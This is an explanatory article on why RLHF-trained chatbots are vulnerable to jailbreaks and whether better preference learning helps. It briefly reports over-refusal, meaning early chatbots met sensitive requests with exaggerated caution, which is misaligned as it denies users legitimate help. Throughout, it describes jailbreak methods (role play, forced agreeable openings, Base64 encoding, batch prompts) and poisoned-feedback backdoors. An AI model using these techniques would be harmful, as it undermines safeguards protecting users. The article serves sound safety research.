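# Why chatbots trained with RLHF can be jailbroken, and whether better preference learning helps

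## How chatbots are trained on preferences, and what a jailbreak is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on people's judgements of their answers. Labellers compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. AI companies use RLHF to make chatbots more helpful and to make them refuse requests for harmful help, such as planning a robbery. But users and researchers keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give harmful help it was trained to refuse. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) listed jailbreaking among the failures that RLHF had not prevented. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks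 and defences, still calls language models "highly susceptible" to jailbreaking.

Chatbots may be vulnerable to jailbreaks partly because of the comparisons used to train them, in which case better preference learning should help. For it to help in this way, four claims must be true: the reward learned from the comparisons ranks some harmful answers above safe ones, researchers can correct this ranking, a chatbot trained on the corrected reward learns the corrected ranking, and the chatbot still follows that ranking under attacks that nobody used in training. Any of these claims could be false while the others are true, and distinguishing them requires some detail about how a labeller's choice changes a chatbot.

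### From a pretrained model to a chatbot

A large language model is first pretrained on an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining gives it a great deal of information, but it still answers questions badly. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and related training, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

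The classic recipe for turning a pretrained model into a chatbot comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers. They then trained GPT-3 to reproduce such answers on about 13,000 prompts, still by predicting the next token. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, teaches a model the form of a conversation.

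Imitation is limited because people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one, and because an example to copy doesn't show the model what to avoid. A comparison includes a worse answer as well as a better one, so in the second step labellers compared answers. The fine-tuned model produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked between four and nine of them at a time. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

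Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model on the pairs. They took a fine-tuned language model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into words, and had it output a single number instead, the score of an answer to a prompt. What ties scores to human choices is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

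$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), so it predicts that labellers will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which widens the gap on pairs where labellers agree and narrows it where they disagree.

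Labellers disagree fairly often. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. A reward model is therefore an estimate based on inconsistent judgements, and the rest of training optimises the chatbot to score highly on it.

In the third step, the chatbot writes answers to prompts, and the reward model scores them. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step, with no human labels. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In this setting, researchers call the chatbot the policy, meaning a probability distribution over the possible answers to each prompt.

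### What the training aims at

If the policy simply chased the highest score, it would sooner or later find strange answers that the reward model overrates. The reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and outside that range its scores mean little. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally the chatbot as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is

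$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and it is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

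This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for complying and 3 for refusing. With $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy refuses 65% of the time. It would refuse 93% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$ and only 40% of the time with $\beta = 2$.

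The formula has two consequences for jailbreaks. First, any answer the reference model might have given keeps some probability, however low its score, because an exponential is never zero. Even a faultless reward therefore makes harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. Second, if the two scores are swapped, so that complying earns 3 and refusing earns 1, the same arithmetic at $\beta = 1$ lowers the probability of refusal to 3%. A reward that ranks a worse answer above a better one is misspecified, and successful training on it makes the chatbot worse on that prompt.

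The solution describes an ideal, though. Real training runs for a limited time on a limited set of prompts, and the model has to generalize from those prompts to others. A jailbreak may look like nothing in the training set, and in that case the formula doesn't guarantee either that it will work or that it will fail.

### Training without a reward model

The third step is expensive and temperamental, and it requires several large models to run together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. Their method, DPO, starts from the solution above and solves it for the reward instead of the policy:

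$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer and far too large to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. That leaves a formula for the labeller's choice that contains only the policy and the reference model. For the policy $\pi$ in training, let $s(y) = \beta\,[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. Where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one and $\sigma$ the logistic function (which turns a gap in scores into a probability), DPO trains the policy to minimise

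$$-\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger change for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. The quantity $s(y)$ acts as a score, which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. It is positive if an answer has become more likely than it was in the reference model and negative if it has become less likely.

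The implicit reward is easy to misread because it measures change from the starting point. In the example above with $\beta = 2$, the ideal policy refuses 40% of the time, up from 20%. The implicit reward is about 1.4 for refusing and −0.6 for complying, a gap of 2, the same as in the original reward. The implicit reward therefore ranks the two answers correctly, but the chatbot still complies with the harmful request 60% of the time because it started at 80%.

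DPO and RLHF have the same objective but use different data. DPO learns from a fixed collection of preference pairs, whereas the reinforcement learning step in RLHF scores answers that the policy has just written. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable in training. According to Lambert, DPO caught on in late 2023, once people found that it needed a lower learning rate, but methods based on reinforcement learning have continued to prevail despite their cost. He also stresses that preference training is now one part of a longer process. Developers combine it with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Each of these stages may contribute to a current chatbot's refusals, so the preference data may not explain every jailbreak.

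### The HH-RLHF dataset

During InstructGPT's training, labellers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful, so it was not a serious attempt at training refusals. The AI company Anthropic pursued both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting dataset, known as HH-RLHF for "helpful and harmless".

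Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with Anthropic's models. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked one, and the conversation went on from there. In the helpfulness task they asked for assistance with anything that text can deal with, and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, a practice called red-teaming, and chose the more harmful reply, which training then treats as the loser of the pair. The company gathered the comparisons in three batches, as its models improved:

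| Models that wrote the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model, before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Early model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, retrained about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The harmlessness data therefore come almost entirely from the weakest models. Because each conversation continued from the worse reply, the dialogues get worse as they go on, and after the first turn the data contain little information about what a really good response to a harmful request would be. Bai and colleagues regretted this choice, which they thought had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Some of their early chatbots also responded to anything remotely sensitive with exaggerated caution, a form of over-refusal.

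Anthropic deliberately let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. At one stage, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers labelled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

The dataset's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind did much worse than chance on the other, which means it had learned something close to the opposite of what the other kind rewards. Training on a mixture worked better, and larger reward models handled the mixture best. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later paper from the company, reports that a chatbot trained on both kinds of data was significantly more harmless than one trained on helpfulness alone. Preference data can therefore teach a chatbot to refuse harmful requests, but that doesn't establish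 whether it will still refuse when someone is trying to defeat its training. The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness is one of the things attackers exploit.

### Jailbreaks and how to count them

Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak formally. An attacker takes a harmful request that the chatbot would normally refuse, transforms it into a different prompt, and submits that prompt. A judge then sees the original request and the chatbot's answer, and decides whether the answer fulfils the request. The judge does not see the transformed prompt, because its wording may have changed too much for the intent to be recognisable.

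The transformations fall into a few classes. In role play, the attacker asks the chatbot to answer as a character who has no rules to follow. An adversarial suffix is a string of seemingly meaningless text, found by an optimisation program, that the attacker adds to the end of the request. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of a compliant answer, and the model continues from there. In multi-turn pressure, the attacker starts with an innocent subject and moves towards the harmful one over several messages. An attacker can also make repeated attempts, submitting many variants of the same request until one works.

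These attacks need different kinds of access. The best-known method for finding suffixes requires access to a model's inner workings, although the suffixes it finds often work on other models too. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) notes that the latest models resist these suffixes better, while multi-turn attacks, in which each message can look harmless, remain effective. Prefilling is possible only where an attacker can write the start of the chatbot's reply, so Xu and colleagues leave it out of their tests, which look for failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. Suffix attacks and prefilling may be less separate than they look, however. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) points out that the standard suffix method builds on the same observation as prefilling, that an answer which begins by agreeing often goes on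 to comply.

The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it makes the policy comply. This rate depends heavily on the choice of requests, the judge, and how many tries the attacker gets. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred works is 63%, so the same chatbot could be reported as 1% or 63%. Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high rate may fail to reproduce from run to run, and that two attacks with equal rates may exploit quite different weaknesses. In a commercial product, input and output filters may also stop what the model itself would have allowed.

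The second measure, the reward-model jailbreak rate, is the share of jailbreak prompts for which a reward model scores a harmful answer above a safe one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) takes the answers from existing ChatGPT and Claude responses to a set of jailbreak prompts, using the 187 pairs in which one chatbot answered harmfully and the other safely. The rate was 52.4% for a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons, 3.7% for one trained on harmlessness comparisons and 25.1% for one trained on both. The last figure does not describe HH-RLHF as Anthropic released it, because the researchers had used GPT-3.5 to relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite aim, so that the prompt no longer indicated which aim a label followed.

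Siththaranjan and colleagues expected that a chatbot trained on a reward with such errors would give the harmful answers, but their measure cannot test this. The reward-model jailbreak rate ignores the margin by which a harmful answer wins. It also ignores how likely the reference model was to give that answer, which the solution to the training objective shows to matter just as much. A jailbreak may also work on a chatbot whose reward model would have scored it correctly, simply because nothing like it came up in training. A fall in the reward-model jailbreak rate is direct evidence that researchers can correct the ranking, but only attack success rates can show that the correction carries over to the chatbot.

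Researchers trying to improve preference learning can change the data, the reward model or the loss. Changing the data means choosing different prompts and pairs, different labelers, or different labeling instructions. The reward model could, for example, score harm separately from helpfulness. The loss is the formula that turns pairs or scores into changes in the policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so to get a reward-model jailbreak rate for a chatbot trained with DPO, researchers must compute it from the implicit reward.

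## Why trained refusals fail under attack

Chatbots that refuse nearly every plainly worded harmful request will comply with many of the same requests once an attacker has rewritten them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, measured the difference on six small open models, two of which they also ran in a mode that reasons before answering. They applied six existing attacks to each of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench, a standard test set, which gave 3,120 attacked prompts. Three of the attacks used role play, and the others forced an agreeable opening, ruled out the usual wording of a refusal, or disguised the request as poetry. Another language model judged whether each answer was safe.

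| Model | Safe answers to plain requests | Safe answers under attack | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.8% | 86.5% | 13.3 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 99.8% | 84.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 79.0% | 21.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 23.4 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B, reasoning | 75.0% | 42.1% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B-Chat | 54.8% | 21.7% | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 97.3% | 52.0% | 45.3 |
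| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.8% | 35.4% | 59.4 |

Safe behaviour on plain requests is a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was only 5 points behind Llama-2-7B-Chat on plain requests but 51 points behind under attack. Llama 2 may owe some of its resistance to a general tendency to refuse, since it refused 83% of attacked prompts from XSTest, a test set designed to detect over-refusal, while Qwen3-8B refused 43%. Resistance also varied with the type of attack. Pangu-Embedded-7B, a Huawei model, gave safe answers 98.5% of the time under the poetry attack but 63.1% under the forced opening.

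The models could still refuse, though. When Wang and colleagues added a standing instruction describing the chatbot as a safe assistant that turns down harmful requests, Qwen3-8B's rate of safe answers under attack rose from 75.6% to 98.8% without retraining. This defence may be weaker than it looks, because nobody had adapted the attacks to the instruction. But the result does mean that the attacks had only suppressed the trained refusals.

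Batch prompts, which combine one harmful question with several others, do more damage. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that on 100 harmful questions, batching raised the attack success rate from 2% to 55% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0% to 65% for Phi-4-14B and from 2% to 82% for Qwen3-8B. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes could detect the harmful question where it appeared, but the signal faded by the end of the prompt, where the model starts to answer. Here too, the harm was detectable inside the model, but the model did not refuse.

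### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

The best-known account of these failures is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two explanations. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these explanations a prominent hypothesis, but added that researchers did not understand well enough why safeguards fail.

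The first explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that puts these aims in conflict. In a forced opening, for example, the attacker tells the chatbot to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase such as "Absolutely!" This instruction is harmless in itself, and training discourages the chatbot from refusing harmless instructions. Once the chatbot has written the phrase, a refusal would be a very unlikely continuation, because people who write "Absolutely!" seldom go on to decline. Both instruction-following and text prediction then favour compliance, and only the safety training opposes it.

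The second explanation, mismatched generalization, is that pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does. A large model learns to read ciphers, computer encodings and rare languages, but has seen few or no refusals of harmful requests written in them. It therefore understands such requests well enough to answer but has never learned to refuse them.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming. They labelled every answer by hand as a refusal, a compliant answer or unclear. To test competing objectives, they compared each attack with a version that changed only the part expected to make it work. GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests when it was made to open with an agreeable phrase, and with 6% when the phrase was replaced by a neutral greeting. Forbidding the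 usual wording of refusals worked on 25% of requests, and reversing those rules to invite an apology worked on none.

These tests support the explanation, but the evidence is limited because they used only 32 requests. The 22% and 6% figures represent seven requests and two, and the forced opening never worked on Claude v1.3. Ruling out refusals worked on Claude for five of the 32 requests, while the reversed rules again worked for none.

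The evidence for mismatched generalization is more striking, because a weaker model resisted one attack by failing to understand it. When the attacker wrote the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols, and asked for the answer in Base64 too, GPT-4 complied 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied only 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear, since it mostly could not read the encoding. The more capable model was more vulnerable, as expected under this explanation. But mismatched generalization doesn't fully explain the attack. Encoding only the request worked 9% of the time on GPT-4, and encoding only the answer worked 6% of the time. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of an answer already written affects whether the model goes on to refuse, a tendency the forced opening also exploits.

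Training a model against one class of attack can leave it vulnerable to others. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play attack failed on it. It even refused a harmless control question in a role-play format. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks succeeded. Combinations of attacks were especially effective, and the best one worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% of requests to Claude.

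*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports a more recent experiment that suggests the same thing. It tested attack techniques on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, across seven categories of harm. One technique alone succeeded in one category (14.3%), adding a second raised this to five (71.4%), and adding a third brought no further gain. The paper argues that this supports mismatched generalization, because safety training had covered the techniques separately but not together. That is plausible, but competing objectives could also explain the result, because each added technique gave the model more instructions to follow. The percentages are also coarse, since each of the seven categories counts for about 14 points.

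### Which of these a better reward could address

A better reward model could help most with mismatched generalization. If it scored refusals above harmful answers even on encoded or otherwise unusual prompts, and developers used such prompts in training, the chatbot would learn to refuse them. Correct scores do little good if nothing like these prompts comes up in training.

The reward model must also be able to interpret what it scores. Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Their argument was about filters, which can't flag a request written in an encoding they can't decode, but it also applies to reward models. Filters do seem to have this weakness, even on prompts in plain English. Kim and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, Meta's model for detecting harmful content, flagged 92%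 of harmful questions presented individually but only 27% in the largest batches tested.

Competing objectives are harder to fix with a better reward. Wei and colleagues traced the problem to the training objective. They noted that InstructGPT's objective included a penalty for moving away from the reference model and a term for predicting pretraining text. Both terms remain even with a better reward, a larger model or more data. They suggested that a full solution might mean bringing human values into pretraining.

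Under the exact solution to the RLHF objective, the odds of refusing rather than complying are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying. In the earlier example, a reward gap of 2 with $\beta = 1$ raised refusals of a harmful request from 20% to 65%. Suppose that an attacker forces the response to open agreeably, and that the reference model then refuses only once in a thousand times. Even if the attack doesn't affect the reward model and the gap stays at 2, the policy refuses only 0.7% of the time. Restoring the 65% refusal rate would require a gap of about 7.5.

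So a jailbreak can succeed even when the reward correctly ranks refusal above compliance. A better reward would help only by favouring refusal much more strongly, and raising the reward for refusal on every request would make the chatbot refuse harmless requests too. Helpfulness and harmlessness also compete within the reward when a single score has to express both and hidden context determines which one a labeller had in mind. This part of the problem can be corrected.

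### Jailbreaks as errors in the reward

In *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2024) make the bolder claim that errors in the reward are the primary cause of jailbreaks. They call a reward $r$ misspecified at a prompt $x$ if $r(x, y^-) > r(x, y^+)$, where $y^+$ is the better answer and $y^-$ the worse. They expect such errors because people label preferences inconsistently and because reward models generalize badly to prompts unlike those in the training data.

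Developers seldom release the reward models behind their chatbots, so Xie and colleagues could not check the inequality directly. They used the implicit reward instead, which compares the finished policy $\pi$ with the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ it started from. Their reward gap is the implicit reward of the safe answer minus that of the harmful one:

$$\Delta(x) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

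The gap is positive if training raised the probability of the safe answer relative to the harmful one, and negative if training lowered it. Xie and colleagues treat a gap near or below zero as a sign of misspecification.

In principle, this gap could help separate the two explanations from 2023, mismatched generalization and competing objectives. If safety training has had no effect on a type of prompt, as in mismatched generalization, the policy behaves just like the reference model and the gap is zero. In the worked example of competing objectives, the gap stays at 2 during the attack, although the chatbot goes from usually refusing to almost never refusing. By Xie and colleagues' definition, that jailbreak would involve no misspecification.

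The researchers checked their measure on five models with backdoors, which are behaviours planted during training that appear only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Each model had its own trigger, which made it give harmful answers to any request. For every request, the researchers took the model's normal answer as the safe one and its answer with the trigger as the harmful one. They then computed the gap with different strings at the end of the prompt and counted how often it was negative.

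| End of the prompt | Share of prompts with a negative gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | about 20% |
| Triggers belonging to the other models | about 40% |
| The model's own trigger | about 99% |

The measure clearly detects the planted trigger, but its results are less clear on other prompts. A fifth of ordinary prompts had a negative gap, and for some models the rate was above 50% with triggers other than their own.

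The test is partly circular. Xie and colleagues compute the implicit reward from the finished policy, and, as they note, such a reward exists for any model fine-tuned from a reference model. Any behaviour therefore corresponds to some reward that would have produced it. If a developer had a perfect reward but stopped training too soon, or if the chatbot learned the right behaviour on the training prompts but failed to extend it to others, the failure would still appear in the implicit reward, as though the original reward had been wrong.

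The way they chose the answers adds to the problem. If one draws answers from the policy at a given prompt, their average implicit reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

and a Kullback-Leibler divergence is never negative. Whatever a policy tends to answer will therefore have a positive implicit reward on average, or at worst zero. With the trigger present, the harmful answers had this advantage, because the researchers had drawn them from the policy on that very prompt. With nothing added, the safe answers had it. The contrast between 20% and 99% would lean in the observed direction even if the labels had nothing to do with it.

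The diagnosis of a faulty reward is right for backdoors, because anyone who plants one through feedback does so with wrong labels. A harder test would take a chatbot that was successfully attacked even though its reward was known to be correct, and check whether the gap stayed positive. Without such a test, a low gap on a successful jailbreak shows little more than that the jailbreak succeeded. Evidence that the original reward was at fault has to come from the labels and from reward models separate from the chatbot.

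### Errors in the labels

Labels are unreliable, as the frequent disagreements between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers suggest. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) tested how training on the labels in HH-RLHF changes a reward model. It compared two versions of a small open model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, one from before training on this dataset and one from after. Across 160,800 pairs, the earlier version ranked the response the labeller chose higher 57% of the time, and the later version did so 74% of the time. On the other 26% of pairs, the later version ranked the rejected response higher, even though it had been trained on this data. On 8% of pairs, the earlier version had matched the labeller's choice and training reversed its ranking.

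The 26% probably includes many pairs whose human labels are wrong or ambiguous, so not all of it is reward model error. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. Where the reward model agreed with the human label both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label 86% of the time. Where the reward model disagreed both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time. The two models were trained separately, which makes a shared mistake less likely, but they could still have a bias in common, and the pairs cover helpfulness as well as harm.

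The later reward model did learn a general preference for harmless text. With other features held constant, the earlier model scored harmless text 0.85 points below harmful text, and the later one scored it 2.09 points above. This 2.94-point shift is large on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2.

Random label errors don't usually change which answer a reward model ranks first, but they can greatly shrink the reward gap between answers. Suppose careful labellers would choose a refusal over a harmful answer 99% of the time, but a fifth of all labels are then reversed at random. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the clean labels imply a reward gap of 4.6. With the noisy labels, the refusal wins only 79% of comparisons, and a reward model that fits them perfectly has a gap of about 1.35. This model still ranks the refusal first, so a test that checks only which answer scores higher would miss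 the change. But if the reference model refuses 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy refuses 96% of the time when trained on the clean labels and 49% when trained on the noisy ones.

Labelling errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones, because a reward model can learn the pattern. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious labeller who adds a secret trigger to some prompts in HH-RLHF's harmlessness data and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Poisoning 4% cut it to about 30%. A reward model with 13 billion parameters was no more resistant than one with 7 billion, and almost any trigger worked.

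Even with 10% of the data poisoned, the reward models were as accurate on ordinary prompts as unpoisoned ones. A developer who measured accuracy in the usual way would not have noticed the poisoning. Even without sabotage, then, a reward model can have good average accuracy and still be wrong about an entire class of prompts.

Getting the backdoor into the chatbot was much harder. Rando and Tramèr found that about 5% of the labels had to be wrong for it to survive both reward modelling and reinforcement learning, ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model. Fewer were enough if training ran longer or the attacker targeted a single topic, such as murder. They attribute the robustness partly to the attacker's limited control. A labeller can corrupt the scores but cannot choose or label the answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. If the chatbot rarely tries a harmful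 answer to a triggered prompt, the mistaken reward rarely reinforces one.

Errors in the reward model therefore do not pass easily to the chatbot. Corrections may not either, because the chatbot learns little from a correct score on an answer it never tries.

It is unclear whether ordinary preference data contain accidental patterns as strong as a planted trigger. Revel and colleagues found what may be a weaker one. When they rewrote answers in a more positive tone, the reward model became more likely to contradict the human choice. Tone is a surface feature that a reward model might pick up from its data and that an attacker can influence.

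### What audits of reward models have found

Reward models score responses to harmful requests differently even when nobody is attacking. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared how they score responses ranging from full compliance to direct refusal. On harmful requests from the CASE-Bench test set, two of the models (QRM-Gemma and a Tülu model) ranked full compliance first regardless of the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. Chatbots trained on these different signals could well learn to refuse different requests. The reward models often ranked partial answers last, although users liked them best.

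Small changes in wording can also shift a reward model's scores. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested 26 popular reward models on chat, mathematics, code and safety. They made ten kinds of change that should not affect which answer is better. Five were to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five were to the answers, such as synonyms, extra length or translation into another language. For each pair of answers, they used the Bradley-Terry formula to compute the reward model's confidence in the better one, then tested whether the change systematically lowered that confidence.

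The reward models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety. The weakness on safety appeared both with requests that a chatbot should accept and with those it should refuse. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, for example, was very stable on code but fragile on safety. Translating the answers to chat prompts significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, and the researchers suspect that many reward models depend more on surface wording than on meaning.

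If harmless changes such as typing errors already narrow the gap on safety prompts, changes chosen by an attacker would probably narrow it further, although a narrower gap does not necessarily mean a reversed ranking. Zang and colleagues also trained chatbots on ten of the reward models, five stable and five fragile, with and without such changes in the training environment. The more fragile the reward model, the more the changes damaged the resulting chatbot (a rank correlation of −0.88). This experiment used general conversation, so it supports the idea that chatbots inherit weaknesses from their reward models but does not show that this happens with refusals.

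The benchmarks behind such audits also contain mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 test items and looked for items on which stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to reject the official answer, which suggests that the official answer is wrong. This method flagged between 4% and 7% of the items analysed in the safety sections of three reward-model benchmarks. Across all the benchmarks, a panel of strong models, whose verdicts GPT-5.4 combined, judged about 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of opinion.

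This error rate is too small to explain the larger failures in the audits, but it makes a difference of two or three points between reward models hard to interpret, especially at the top of a ranking. The choices of one high-scoring model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, matched 78% of the suspect official answers, against 38% for comparable models. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

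The most direct evidence on jailbreaks comes from using reward models to score safe and harmful answers to jailbreak prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with existing jailbreak prompts to measure a reward model's jailbreak rate. Kim and colleagues later ran a similar test with batch prompts, which mix one harmful question with harmless ones. They had four open reward models score three responses: one that refuses every question, one that refuses only the harmful question, and one that answers everything. As the number of harmless questions grew, the scores of both safe responses fell relative to full compliance on all four models. Past a certain batch size, full compliance scored higher than refusing everything, though refusing only the harmful question still scored highest.

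Whether these rewards count as misspecified thus depends on which safe response is compared with the jailbreak. The best response still scored highest, though by a smaller margin, while a clumsier but still safe one scored below the jailbreak. A chatbot that tends to refuse either all of a prompt or none of it would learn the wrong behavior from these scores, but one that often tries selective refusal might learn the right behavior.

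Kim and colleagues computed these scores with four separate reward models rather than from the chatbots they attacked, which avoids the circularity in the reward gap. These models are stand-ins, because the ones used to train the chatbots are not public. Still, the gap in scores and the attack success rate both level off as batches get larger, and putting the harmful question later in the batch preserves more of the gap and makes the attack less successful. This could be because the chatbots learned from rewards with the same weakness, or because reward models and chatbots are built from similar language models and become worse at detecting harmful questions in the same circumstances.

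Helpfulness explains part of the pattern. As the batch grows, a response that refuses everything leaves more harmless questions unanswered, and its single score reflects both that loss and the harm avoided. But the score gap between selective refusal and full compliance also narrows, and helpfulness on the harmless questions can't explain that, because both responses answer them equally well and differ only on the harmful one.

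## What happens when one reward score must serve two aims

A reward model gives each answer a single score. If labellers judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, that score has to combine the two aims. The rule for combining them comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels, and nobody chooses it. Under this rule, the score depends on how often an answer wins its comparisons and hardly at all on how much each comparison matters, so the model can score a harmful answer above a refusal even when every label is correct.

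### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. They write the value of an answer $y$ as $u(y,z)$, where $z$ is the hidden context. The labeller knows $z$ and picks the answer with the higher value, but the reward model has to learn a single score for each answer, whatever $z$ is.

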